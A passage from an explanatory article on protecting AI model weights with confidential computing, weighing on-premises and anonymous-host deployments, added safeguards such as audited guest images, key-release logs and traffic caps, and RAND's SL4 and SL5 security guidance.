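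He doesn't explain how the machine detects tampering, and KU Leuven said its own interposer leaves no trace. It is also unclear who owns the hardware. Driggers says it belongs to Cirrascale or the customer, while Sambi (2026), in *New innovations in Google Distributed Cloud*, says the air-gapped version runs on hardware Google supplies.

NVIDIA's statements about deployments on customers' premises are hard to reconcile. In its reference architecture, NVIDIA says the model provider "retains exclusive control of model weights". But NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* says confidential computing doesn't protect against physical attacks or side channels in such a deployment. The white papers exclude only "sophisticated" physical attacks. The claim of exclusive control is therefore reasonable for software attacks but not for a customer willing to attach equipment to the server.

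The developer can still limit what it could lose by choosing which model to send. Google's documentation for the connected service lists only Gemini 2.5 Flash, which is far from Google's strongest model, though Sambi announced a preview of newer Flash models on Blackwell servers.

### An unknown host

An anonymous provider might join Manifold Labs' network to steal weights, and the owner would have nobody to sue. Patidar and colleagues describe an extra safeguard that ties each VM to the internet address it had when it first passed attestation. This makes it harder to copy the encrypted disk and start it elsewhere, but a provider attacking its own server can keep the same address.

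The service runs its GPUs in Protected PCIe mode, so the traffic between them is unencrypted, and nobody has inspected the building that houses them. Patidar and colleagues also describe the GPUs' memory as encrypted, but according to NVIDIA, Hopper's GPU memory is not.

Interposers are cheap enough that an unknown host is a poor place for valuable weights, though it is a more reasonable choice for running a public model.

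### What each added measure covers

| Measure | Weakness it covers | When it doesn't help |
|---|---|---|
| Guards and vetted technicians | Interposers and other physical attacks | The guards work for the thief |
| A small guest image that all parties can audit | Bugs and hidden code in software that can read the weights | The flaw is in NVIDIA's closed-source code |
| Two people to approve each key-policy change | One stolen account or dishonest employee | The attacker breaks the VM after it has the key |
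| Limits on outgoing traffic | Compromised software sending the weights away | The thief runs the network |
| Deadlines for firmware updates | Known flaws | No fix is available yet |
| A log of every key release | Decryption that nobody authorised | The theft is over before anyone reads the log |

Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend keeping the guest image small by starting from an empty container and adding only the libraries the program needs. The program should be able to load any model and shouldn't contain secrets, so the other parties can read all of its code. They can then build it themselves and check that the result matches the version in use. Without this check, whoever built the image could have added code that copies the weights.

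Pattern Labs and Anthropic also suggest keeping the key service offline except when a server needs to load the weights. If the owner connected it for one hour a month, an attacker could reach it for only 12 of the 8,760 hours in a year. But a server that crashes at night would have to wait until someone reconnects the key service.

Traffic limits work well for weights because a model's text output is so much smaller than its weights. A server that produces 10,000 tokens per second, at about 4 bytes each, sends 40 KB of text per second. With outbound traffic capped at that rate, copying out the 140 GB model would take about 40 days, even if stolen data replaced every answer. The developer can enforce such a limit in its own data centre, but on a customer's premises the customer controls the network and can remove the limit.

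Update deadlines should apply to guest images as well as firmware. If the key service still accepts an old image with a known flaw, an attacker can start that image, break into it and get the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this "Bring Your Own Vulnerable Enclave". But strict deadlines can cause long outages. An owner with a 30-day deadline might have had to take the model offline for months while waiting for AMD's platform firmware update against Mior.

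An owner who started ten servers and sees eleven key releases in the log would know that something was wrong. The log wouldn't reveal that an attestation quote was forged, because a good forgery looks like any other quote. The people who can change the key policy shouldn't be able to edit the log.

### Is it good enough against a state?

The best-known guidance on this question is *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the research organisation RAND, which defines five security levels. The top two, SL4 and SL5, are meant to withstand attackers ranging from state-sponsored groups to the most capable nation-states. Pattern Labs and Anthropic report that for both levels, RAND strongly recommends confidential computing where it is available, on these conditions:

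- The TEE includes protections against physical attacks.
- The key that encrypts the weights originates in the TEE and stays there.
- Someone has specified, audited and signed all the code in the TEE in advance, and the audit confirms that it doesn't leak the weights.

Current servers with NVIDIA GPUs don't clearly meet these conditions. Their physical protection is partial at best, and the owner would need NVIDIA's help to audit CUDA and the GPU's firmware.

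The condition on keys is also difficult to meet. Pattern Labs and Anthropic read it as requiring the key service to run inside the same TEE as the model. Some confidential VMs have no safe place to store a key when they shut down, so the service might have to stay on permanently. A separate confidential VM for keys, on premises the owner controls, would be easier to run and would let the owner refuse later requests for keys. But it wouldn't meet the condition under that reading, because the key would have to be sent to the model's VM.

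For SL5, RAND also recommends a team of experts who search for unknown flaws in everything that protects the weights, including the confidential computing components. This is sensible because NVIDIA's mode has had little outside analysis.

Commentators differ on how much confidential computing helps developers reach SL5. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* calls it an important step, because anyone stealing the weights would have to break the same protections that secure users' prompts. Although its author supports the technology, *Confidential Computing’s Inconvenient Truth* (2026) is more sceptical, citing a list of vulnerabilities that grows every year and attestation infrastructure that "does not work at scale".

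Much of this disagreement depends on whether confidential computing adds to other security or replaces it. In a developer's guarded data centre, a state that has hacked the host still needs another flaw to reach the weights, and using that flaw risks revealing it. This extra barrier is worth having even if such flaws are found every year. On a customer's premises, a state that controls or can pressure the customer may need only an interposer and some time. A developer shouldn't send weights there if it would be a disaster for a state to steal them.
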